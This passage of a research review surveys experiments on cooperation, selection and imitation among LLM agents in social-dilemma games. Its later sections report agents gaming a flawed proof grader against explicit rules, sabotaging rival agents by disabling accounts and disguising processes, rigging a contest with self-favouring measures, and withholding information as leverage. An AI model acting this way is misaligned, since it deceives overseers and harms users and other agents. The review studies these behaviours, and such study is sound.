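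Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied another threshold game, in which five models chose every move themselves. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a fixed probability. They proved that if this probability is below 100%, total contributions in a stable outcome are either zero or exactly 120. Contributions are wasted if the total falls short of 120, and someone could safely have contributed less if it exceeds 120. A total of 120 is stable only if the probability of catastrophe is at least 50%.

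Four of the models paid about their fair share of 20 units at every positive risk, and Grok 4.20 paid far more. The models did not carefully adjust their payments to the risk, and four of the five paid even when it was zero and the money could achieve nothing. Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of Qwen agents almost always narrowly missed the target.

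Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation. In a population of one group of six, selection favoured Qwen. With 30 agents in randomly formed groups, it favoured Qwen when the risk was 10%, but at 50% or 90% it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its share.

Population size affects which agents get copied. For example, suppose each agent in a group that misses its target has a 90% chance of losing its savings. One Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents and causes them to miss the target, leaving Qwen with 22 units and each Gemini agent with 20. Their expected payoffs are therefore 2.2 and 2. If the six compare themselves only with one another, Qwen looks more successful and the others copy it. In a population of 30, most Gemini agents play in groups without Qwen and keep all 20 units. A Gemini agent then averages about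 17 units, so hardly anyone copies Qwen.

In this example, adding a seventh agent reverses the result, which fits the finding that the winner changed at seven or eight agents. Likewise, an owner at the ticket site who looks only at rivals in the same queue may copy a grabber that did badly, because everyone else in that queue did even worse.

The winners changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed a candidate. Their method also could not produce a lasting mixture, because it assumes new variants are very rare.

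### Restraint in rich and poor environments

Interest in these problems grew after GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language models shared a renewable resource. Most groups failed to preserve it, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the groups did better when a prompt spelled out what would happen if everyone overfished.

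Gupta and colleagues built a harder version without such explanations. Ten villagers fish in a lake that holds up to 300 fish. Each chooses how much effort to spend fishing, and the catch depends on that effort and on how many fish are left. Each villager must eat a fixed amount per round. Villagers can also fine one another. They see what others did and earned, then propose and vote on a rule for the village. A run ends when the fish population collapses or a villager starves.

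The lake replaces at most 15 fish per round (1.5 per villager) in the harsh environment and at most 45 in the rich one. Gupta and colleagues first simulated villagers that followed simple rules. Wholly altruistic villages lasted longest in the harsh environment because they did not empty the lake. In the rich environment, they sometimes let a member starve while there were still fish to catch, so selfish villages lasted longer. Mixed villages did best there, and the researchers suggest this was because villagers had more varied behavior to imitate.

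The two types also differed in how readily they fined others, so fishing habits alone may not explain the results. The paper's description and its list of settings are inconsistent about which type punished more.

Language models only partly followed this pattern. Gupta and colleagues gave agents a starting belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and ran seven models for up to 50 rounds. In the harsh environment, villages of larger models lasted longer when they were altruistic than when they were selfish, while villages of smaller models soon collapsed whatever their beliefs. In the rich environment, smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs. Mixed villages did not consistently do best.

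The choice of model mattered more than the starting beliefs. In the rich environment, the model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, and the proportion of altruists explained 2%. In the harsh environment, the proportion of altruists had no significant effect overall, although its effect differed between models.

These experiments show that the environment can determine whether restraint helps a group survive, but not what mix of altruistic and selfish villagers would remain after selection. The language-model villagers reacted to what they saw instead of copying one another's strategies, and the run stopped at the first death. In a selfish village that outlasts an altruistic one, a few villagers might still have done better by fishing less. To learn what selection favours, researchers would have to compare altruistic and selfish villagers in the same village, or let successful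 villages found new ones.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the effects of imitation and voting separately. Villages with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, those with only imitation lasted about 18, and those with only voting lasted 27. Voting villages that began with selfish beliefs lasted 38 rounds. Gupta and colleagues think imitation can be harmful because villagers copy neighbours who are doing well only in the short term, such as those who overfish before the lake runs out.

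### Why the results for pairs look different

In the two-player experiments without noise, aggressive strategies never did better than chance, but in large groups, Selfish strategies won every game. Zúñiga Bolívar noted this conflict and asked whether the copying process or population size could explain it. Different models are unlikely to be the reason, because GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's first study of pairs, yet its Selfish strategies were the most successful in two of the three games with groups of 64.

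"Scale" could mean the number of agents that play together or the number that copy one another. The evidence suggests that the number playing together is what reduces cooperation. The study of hundreds of agents had 512 users in every simulation, and changing only the group size from 4 to 64 reduced contributions to the public good from 63% to 4%. A larger population is not harmful in itself, and it helped the fair-share model in the calculations by Huynh and colleagues. Game length may also have contributed, because pairs played 1,000 rounds and a defector could suffer retaliation for much longer than in a 20-round game.

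The role of anonymity is less clear because none of these experiments changed it alone. In an earlier version of the study of hundreds of agents, the models were told that everyone's past actions would be visible. Selfish types still won all three games in groups of 64, though the models and the copying process were also different. Visibility may not help much if an agent has only one way to respond. In the public goods game, a player who knows who defected can punish the defector only by withholding its point from the whole group.

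In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested agents in this position by placing 625 copies of a language model on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Agents saw what every neighbour had done but had to make the same choice towards all four. They cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 24% when the neighbours changed every round. These figures are low partly because of the model used, Llama 4, which the researchers chose from nine candidates because it came closest to the 37% cooperation of people in the same experiment.

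The imitation rule seems to matter more in small groups than in large ones. The earlier version of the study let the 64 most successful agents keep their set-ups and filled the other places by copying agents in proportion to their payoffs. In groups of 64, the selfish attitude won under both rules. In groups of 4 playing the resource game, the Collective attitude won all 100 runs under the earlier rule, but under the later one its share ranged from 12% to 61%, depending on the strength of selection.

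Small groups help cooperators, and the direct effect of group size on payoffs is a better explanation for this than the form of group selection suggested in the earlier version. If half the assistants are Collective, about one in 16 random groups of 4 consists entirely of them, and its members earn a lot and attract imitators. A random group of 64 will almost never be all Collective. But if such lucky groups were the main cause, playing 16 games between updates instead of 4 should have weakened cooperation, because luck would average out, and it made almost no difference.

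Copying whole groups might have a larger effect. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individual agents but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. When assistants belong to different owners, selection will usually act on individuals, because each owner sees and copies single set-ups.

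## Experiments that add reputation, punishment or contracts

In the games with shared resources, agents could rarely respond to a defector without hurting everyone else. Reputation, fines and contracts let them target one agent. Researchers have tried all three with language models, and a few have also copied the successful agents to see whether cooperation persists under selection.

### Ten generations of donors

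*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports the first experiment of this kind. Twelve agents, all using the same model, start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds they meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair may give any part of what it has to the other, which receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. Agents end with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives.

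Donors can use reputation. They see what share of resources the recipient gave away when it was last a donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After the last round, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times for each of three models.

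Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash they rose only slightly, and in several runs they rose and then crashed. Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails when initial giving is below some threshold. The population would then have two stable states, as the theory of reputation predicts. But with only five runs, even if initial giving had no effect, the three successful runs would have had the three most generous starts one time in ten.

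It is unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In Claude's best run, generous agents were more likely to survive in six of the ten generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. Claude may simply make strategies more generous when it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, which Pilgrim and colleagues give as a reason for including a version without selection in their market experiment.

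Donors nearly always knew the recipient's last gift, and each gift was worth twice its cost. Nowak's condition for reputation requires agents to know more than *c*/*b* (here half) of their partners' reputations, so all three models met it, including the one that failed. Meeting the condition means that cooperation can last if agents use reputations well, but it does not guarantee that they will. When donors could see only one step back instead of three, Claude's improvement shrank and Gemini's disappeared.

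In another version of Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents did it in 1.7%, with little effect. Claude agents ended up richer than they had without punishment, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in 7,200 encounters across five runs. The threat of punishment may have made Claude agents more generous, or those five runs may have gone better by chance.

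### Reputation among newer models

OpenAI's low ranking did not carry over to Zúñiga Bolívar's first study of newer models playing in pairs. Newer models also seem to judge reputations in ways that support cooperation better. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked language models to judge donors, then put their judgements into a model of the donor game. Most model families are moving away from a rule that counts every refusal to help against the donor, even a refusal to help a defector.

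In a large collective, agents may know about others only from what they hear. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let each recipient send everyone a message about how its donor behaved. They proved that gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if the game has no known end and agents value the next round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the current one. Without gossip or another public record, such agents should never donate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did, but GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time.

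Gossip increased cooperation, and agents gradually shunned persistent defectors. Models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to donate when a good reputation made it worthwhile and to refuse otherwise. Ordinary chat models often donated even when it could not benefit them. This generosity would not last under selection, because agents that gave nothing would earn more.

### Four mechanisms compared

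In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several mechanisms on the same six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a price-cutting contest called the traveller's dilemma. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

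- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and see their partners' recent moves. In a fuller version, they also see the moves of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its rules in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree to pay one another depending on what each does.

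For mediation and contracts, the agents wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues then estimated the effect of selection. They started with equal shares of the six models and applied the replicator equation for 1,000 steps, using the average payoffs from the games. In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

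| Mechanism | Equal shares of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' moves only | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection led to almost complete cooperation rather than a lasting mixture of cooperation and defection. With repetition, the payoff rose from 33% to 99% in the public goods game and from 77% to 98% in the prisoner's dilemma.

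Much of the increase came from removing models that played badly. GPT-4o sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable", even when it had identified one action as always better. Selection changed only the shares of the six models, so the calculation does not show what would happen if someone introduced an agent designed to exploit the survivors.

The starting shares may also matter. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism allows full cooperation among rational players, but universal defection also remains possible under each. Their prisoner's dilemma has R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, and matches last five rounds on average. With these values, the formula for the rest point implies that tit-for-tat spreads among defectors only if it starts above a quarter of the population. The calculation began with six models that mostly cooperated under repetition, so it did not test whether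 a few cooperators could spread among defectors.

A good mediator removes this barrier. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate earn 2 each. If one delegates and the other defects, each earns 1, the same as when both defect. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and is better whenever the partner also delegates, so it can spread from any starting share, although slowly at first. At the ticket site, a shared booking service could act as the mediator by sending single requests as long as every assistant used it.

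A contract can give cooperators an advantage from the start. Suppose each player who cooperates collects 1.5 points from its partner. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each still earns 2. If only one cooperates, both earn 1.5. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, as long as the transfer exceeds the 1 point that a player gains by defecting. The assistants at the ticket site could each put down a deposit and forfeit it to the others if they sent duplicates.

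Something has to enforce such agreements, and in the experiment the software did so automatically. Contracts can also distribute the gains unevenly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs, and the gap narrowed under selection.

Reputation did worst, even though the agents had enough information for it to work in theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff was 41% with the simpler records and 36% with the fuller ones. Across the games, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. More information also lowered cooperation, the opposite of what Vallinder and Hughes found. Tewolde and colleagues did not test reputation under selection because players changed partners every round,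 so payoffs could not be calculated for each pairing of models.

### Punishment and reasoning

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents decide whether to join a group that allowed punishment. Seven copies of one model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between two groups and then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

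A small amount of punishment could outweigh the gain from contributing nothing. If all seven agents join the same group, a member gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If each of the other six spends 1 token on punishing it, the agent loses 18 tokens.

Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 69% and 94% of their tokens on average. The reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series, contributed between 27% and 63%. People in an earlier version of the experiment contributed about 92%. Llama 3.3 contributed slightly more than that, while groups of o1-mini eventually stopped contributing.

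People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse. Even so, punishment could reduce what agents earned. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment removes 4 tokens from the group in total. Agents running o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which should have earned them about 47.5 per round. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The gap equals about 2.6 punishments per agent per round. This figure comes from a single run, but it shows why a contribution rate alone can be misleading.

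These results suggest that reasoning makes models less cooperative, but later evidence is less clear. Without any added mechanism, nearly all the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected almost every time, including the two that did not use reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that newer models may all have learned from examples of reasoning during training. They also told models to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperate when cooperation benefits them. Together, these studies suggest that reasoning makes models respond more strongly to incentives, which lowers cooperation only where models gain more by defecting.

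Giving models the option to punish does not reliably increase cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), it slightly lowered contributions for models of every size, whereas it had raised people's contributions in the last round by about twelve tokens. Agents may also be reluctant to make rules about punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six agents could propose and vote on their own rules. In 30 runs across three games, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. Some groups adopted a 5% penalty for low contributions but did not specify how to enforce it.

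Niranjani and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to find rules for the same agents. In the public goods game, the search produced rules that told agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who did not. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combined productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that voted on rules and 0.33 for groups without any. The search selected whole sets of rules by how well the group did, so punishers did not have to compete with agents that left the punishing to others. When the researchers changed the game so that contributions lost value, groups with the evolved rules kept contributing and did worse than the other two kinds of group.

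In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues let punishers compete with other agents. Eight agents shared restaurant bills, so ordering an expensive meal passed part of its cost on to the others. Some agents punished those that ordered expensive meals, some also punished agents that failed to punish, and some cooperated without punishing. Agents could copy others that did better, and explicit punishment helped cooperation become the norm.

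This is an easy test of punishment. The only defectors were "reluctant cooperators", instructed to defect until someone punished them and then to cooperate forever. Each defector therefore had to be punished only once, which kept the punishers' losses low. Punishers facing agents that kept defecting would lose out repeatedly, which is when second-order free-riding does the most damage.

### Help that costs nothing

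An agent may fail to help for reasons other than selfishness. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents would cooperate when they had no conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy. The researchers told all agents to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for every missing piece and answered every request completed 204 tasks.

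OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, and the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. They tested a model's willingness to help by having software send all the requests, so that the model mainly had to answer them. To test competence, they had software answer every request, which left the model to ask for the right pieces and submit its work.

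| Model | Normal | Requests automated (willingness) | Answers automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but did poorly because it was bad at the work. OpenAI's three models in the table were good at the work but withheld information. About 39% of o3's private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of the notes from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it had no need to bargain.

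The test of willingness is imperfect. Automating requests should make the work easier, but o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17%. It had answered 95% of requests in the normal version. It may have struggled with the large number of automatic requests, or it may have been less willing to help agents that had not asked it themselves. Its willingness therefore seems to depend on the situation.

These agents gained nothing by withholding, so it was not selfish in the sense of taking a larger payoff at others' expense. We can't tell from a cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma whether agents defect because they are selfish, confused or in the habit of bargaining. The reason matters for selection, because a selfish agent may spread while a confused one may disappear because it does its work badly.

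A small bonus for each piece sent, worth 10% of a task, raised o3's output by 191%, to about half the maximum, but did little for models that already shared freely. Telling agents exactly when to ask, send and submit raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped most models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

Yadav and colleagues did not copy successful agents, but their payoffs suggest that sharing would be a disadvantage if owners copied the highest earners among the ten. The sharer loses nothing, but its competitors earn more. A piece of information is worth about a quarter of a task to its recipient, which raises the average earnings of the nine competitors by about 2.8% of a task. A bonus of 10% would more than make up for this, so it could help sharing survive selection as well as encourage agents to share.

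### Which mechanisms have faced selection

The table compares each mechanism with the condition under which it should work. As before, *b* is the benefit of helping and *c* its cost.

| Mechanism | Condition | Was it met? | Test under selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Chance of another round above *c*/*b* | Yes: 80%, with 50% needed | Yes, among six models |
| Reputation | Chance of knowing a partner's record above *c*/*b* | Yes: nearly 100%, with 50% needed | Only by Vallinder and Hughes |
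| Gossip | Next round worth at least *c*/*b* of the current one | Assumed in the proof | None |
| Mediation | Staying out earns no more than mutual defection | By most proposals | Yes, among six models |
| Contracts | Payment above the gain from defecting | By most proposals | Yes, among six models |
| Punishment | Fine above the gain from defecting, and punishers earn as much as other cooperators | First part affordable, second part uncertain | Two small experiments |
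| Bonus for sharing | Bonus above the average gain to competitors | Yes, by the estimate above | None |

Contracts and mediation have the best support, since both theory and calculated selection favour them. They also depend most on an outside authority, which must hold the deposits or carry out the mediator's rules. Repetition needs no authority, but it works only for agents that keep meeting the same partners.

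The evidence on reputation and punishment is weaker on the questions that matter most for large collectives. None of these studies tested gossip under selection, or let agents that choose a punishing group compete with agents that avoid it. The test of reputation under selection used copies of a single model in each run and had no control with random copying, so it can't show how much of the change was due to selection. Researchers could fill part of this gap by repeating the donor game with several models in the same population, removing agents at random in half the runs, and adding a few agents that always defect to any population that reaches full cooperation.

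## Groups of agents that researchers left to organise themselves

In most experiments on cooperation among agents, researchers choose the game, the possible moves and often the rule for copying. Some researchers have instead given agents tools, a place to talk and sometimes a task, then watched what they did. These researchers did not replace unsuccessful agents with copies of successful ones, but behaviour could still spread by imitation, and agents were not limited to the moves in a payoff table.

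### Conversation before a game

Lai and colleagues proposed the idea of free-formed collectives. They argue that agents which talk freely come to share prosocial norms, and that these norms protect the group from bad members. To illustrate this, they put ten agents running Claude 2.1, with no assigned roles or goals, into a simulated cocktail party. In each of 30 rounds, agents could invite one another to chat, accept or refuse invitations, and leave conversations. Over time, the agents talked to fewer different partners and formed small clusters.

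Some of the agents then played a public goods game in pairs. Each player had $100 and could put any part of it into a pot, which the game increased by 30% and split equally. A player got back 65 cents of each dollar it contributed, so it earned the most by contributing nothing, whatever its partner did. Agents that had not attended the party contributed $72.50 on average. Agents paired with one they had often talked to at the party averaged $87.80, and those paired with one they had never talked to averaged $97.

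Lai and colleagues also made agents play against a partner that contributed nothing. In their next game, agents without party experience contributed only $34, while agents from the party cut their contributions from $100 to about $80 in one group and $87 in another. Agents without party experience also became less trusting of their next partner, but agents from the party did not.

Lai and colleagues call this robustness, but it could be a weakness under selection. A second defector would earn $122 from an agent that contributes $34 and $152 from one that contributes $80. The party made agents slower to cut their contributions, which helps a group recover from one bad encounter but also rewards anyone who keeps exploiting the group.

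The demonstration is also small, with results from two pairs and two groups of three, all drawn from one party. However, a repeat with Claude 3 Opus also found higher contributions after a party ($87 against $69). The comparison agents had held no conversations, so any long, friendly chat might have had the same effect as a shared norm. Lai and colleagues noticed that the conversations were relentlessly positive, which they attribute to the model's training.

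### A cheat that spread through a shared library

A larger group of agents had a real task and a reason to compete. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which Google DeepMind researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple to unsolved, to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. The instructions stated that proofs must be genuine and that cheating would earn no credit.

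The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that made it accept worthless proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that agents that went to the library to learn good technique found fraudulent proofs there, worked out why the grader had accepted them, and saved the method in their own notes. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

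The researchers sorted the agents by what they did:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without noticing |

Each problem closed permanently once an agent had an accepted proof, so when a cheating agent got a proof accepted first, honest agents lost the chance to earn anything from that problem. If every agent with a proof could have earned credit, the honest agents would have lost only their place in the ranking.

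Cheating was also much faster. During the honest period, the 100 agents solved about 0.65 problems per minute. If the cheats then claimed all 34 remaining problems, at most 14 agents were claiming about 1.26 per minute, which is at least 14 times the earlier rate per agent, even though the remaining problems were probably harder.

Honesty was at first the better choice for an agent that believed the warning about cheating. But each unpunished cheat made the warning less believable and left fewer problems for honest agents, so even agents that had started out unwilling became more likely to cheat. One agent that switched to cheating decided that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest work after repeatedly losing problems to agents that submitted fake solutions with a fraction of the effort.

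### A balance or an unfinished takeover

Agents in this group copied one another's methods, though nobody copied the agents themselves. The methods differed, other agents could reproduce them, and some spread faster than others, so the methods, rather than the agents, met Lewontin's conditions for evolution. The grader controlled which proofs entered the library, and therefore which methods could spread through it. A genuine proof mainly helps with similar problems, whereas the cheat worked on problem after problem. The agent that discovered the cheat recorded it as something to keep for future runs. If a later group had started with those notes, it would have inherited the cheat.

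The final shares do not look like a stable mixture, because most agents never faced the choice between cheating and refusing. Only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the flaw, and 14 of those (37%) cheated. If the other 62 had found out and cheated at the same rate, there would have been about 23 more cheaters.

Five of the 29 agents that held back at first later cheated, and neither Clark nor The Next Web mentions a cheat that returned to honest work. Cheating stopped spreading because there were no problems left, not because honest agents and cheats were doing equally well.

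Cheating might not have taken over completely, however. The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats and were spreading warnings, so opposition could have grown too. A run with many more problems would show which spread faster, especially if researchers recorded when each agent changed sides. The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs, so the discovery was not a fluke. Similar shares of cheats across long runs would be stronger evidence for a balance.

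### Objectors without sanctions

Whistleblowing was prosocial because it took time an agent could have spent earning credit. One agent audited the library and messaged three others. Another confirmed that the cheat worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Others proposed repairs to the grader or demanded that the organisers cancel the fraudulent credit and reopen the problems. They sent complaints to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run.

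None of this lowered a cheat's score. Agents that quit or boycotted the task may have helped the cheats by leaving them with fewer competitors. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Cancelling a fraudulent proof and reopening the problem would have removed the whole gain from cheating without a further fine.

The usual difficulty in theoretical models of punishment is that agents leave enforcement to others. Here, nearly a quarter of the agents volunteered for it but lacked the means. That willingness might not last if owners copied the agents with the most credit, because an agent that spends its time auditing proofs earns less than one that ignores the problem.

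The DeepMind researchers recommend gradual penalties and ways to resolve disputes, like those in Ostrom's rules. Closing the library would have slowed the cheat, but it would also have hidden the evidence that whistleblowers used to expose it. Agents may also build their own channels, as OpenAI's agents did in a July 2026 incident.

### Agents with incompatible orders

The agents in the mathematics group shared a goal but disagreed about how to reach it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when agents had conflicting goals. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several models.

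Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own programs as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force, where one agent locked out the rest; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed on a solution; and conflicts that never ended.

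With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. Even in some episodes with Mythos models that ended in a truce, one agent first locked out the others and later restored their access.

Greater ability did not reliably make agents gentler. Anthropic found that its more capable models could also take forceful action sooner.

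These conflicts resemble the contests between Hawks and Mice. An episode that ended by force could contain one aggressive agent and two passive ones, but all three were copies of the same model. They differed because of their instructions and what had happened during the episode. Copying the winner's model would therefore not necessarily produce more aggressive agents.

Selection could still act on differences between models, but the direction would depend on who copies them. An owner who wants the program written in one particular language benefits from an agent that locks out its rivals, while a company that owns all three agents would prefer a model that makes peace.

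Even when agents settle a conflict peacefully, the result can work against their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up the task their own users had set. The winner of one contest had looked for measures that seemed neutral but were likely to favour it.

### When identical agents act alike

Agents running the same model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of a project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings.

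Another experiment produced a problem similar to the one at the ticket site. Agents had to get their jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity, and without another way to coordinate, they flooded it with up to 30 requests per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A mixture of cooperation and defection needs some agents to defect while others cooperate. In the earlier snowdrift example, two agents that each cooperate two thirds of the time and decide independently earn 2.67 each on average. If they always make the same choice, both refuse to shovel in a third of their meetings, and the average falls to 2. The loss is proportional to the correlation between their choices.

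If the members of a population always act alike but change their behaviour together over time, their long-run average could still look like a stable mixture of behaviours. But selection could not favour one behaviour over another, because there would be only one to copy at any moment.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much acting alike matters when agents cannot communicate. They had 13 models play single-round games, telling each that its partners were running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 as a benchmark for players who choose independently and cannot gain by changing only their own strategy. Copies generally did well in games that rewarded making the same choice, but several models with downloadable weights scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded different choices.

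Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly every kind of game, so identical agents can sometimes take different roles without talking. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test these two models in larger teams, where most of the other models did much worse than in pairs.

### Why similarity can preserve a mixture of models

When copies of one model act alike, they lose their variety, but this can help a second model survive. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) studied a game in which agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

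Suppose the weaker agents choose side A 60% of the time, and the stronger agents notice and choose side B 80% of the time. On average, each weaker agent adds 0.2 to A's lead and each stronger agent subtracts 0.6. The sides balance when a quarter of the agents are stronger ones. Below that share, B is usually less crowded and the stronger agents win. Above it, they make B the crowded side and lose.

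In general, the balance is at

*f*\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

where *f*\* is the share of stronger agents, ½ + ε is the chance that a weaker agent chooses the crowd's favoured side, and *q* is the chance that a stronger agent chooses the other side.

Chong and colleagues did not copy the winners, but their formula implies that if owners did, the stronger model would spread when rare and decline when common, which is the condition for a stable mixture. This would be a balance between models rather than between cooperation and selfishness, since neither model need be more cooperative than the other. It also depends on the stronger agents continuing to act alike.

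Their pilot with 11 agents partly fits this prediction. A single strong agent had a small, uncertain advantage over the weaker agents, two or three strong agents had none, and six did worse than the weaker ones. The measured balance was at about 13% strong agents, compared with a predicted 14%, although the plausible range for the prediction was 7% to 25%. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the stronger model's advantage, because agents seldom used the number to make their choices.

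More varied agents do not always do better together. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites theory in which varied behaviour, rather than individual sophistication, makes groups share a limited resource efficiently. In Johnson's experiments, however, differences between agents could help or harm the group, depending on how scarce the resource was.

Agents that start out identical can also become different through experience. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to search software for security flaws, and the agents built different tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Lai and colleagues' agents likewise developed separate interests as they talked. A new agent would inherit such differences only if someone copied its predecessor's memory or tools along with the model.

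### Cooperation against customers

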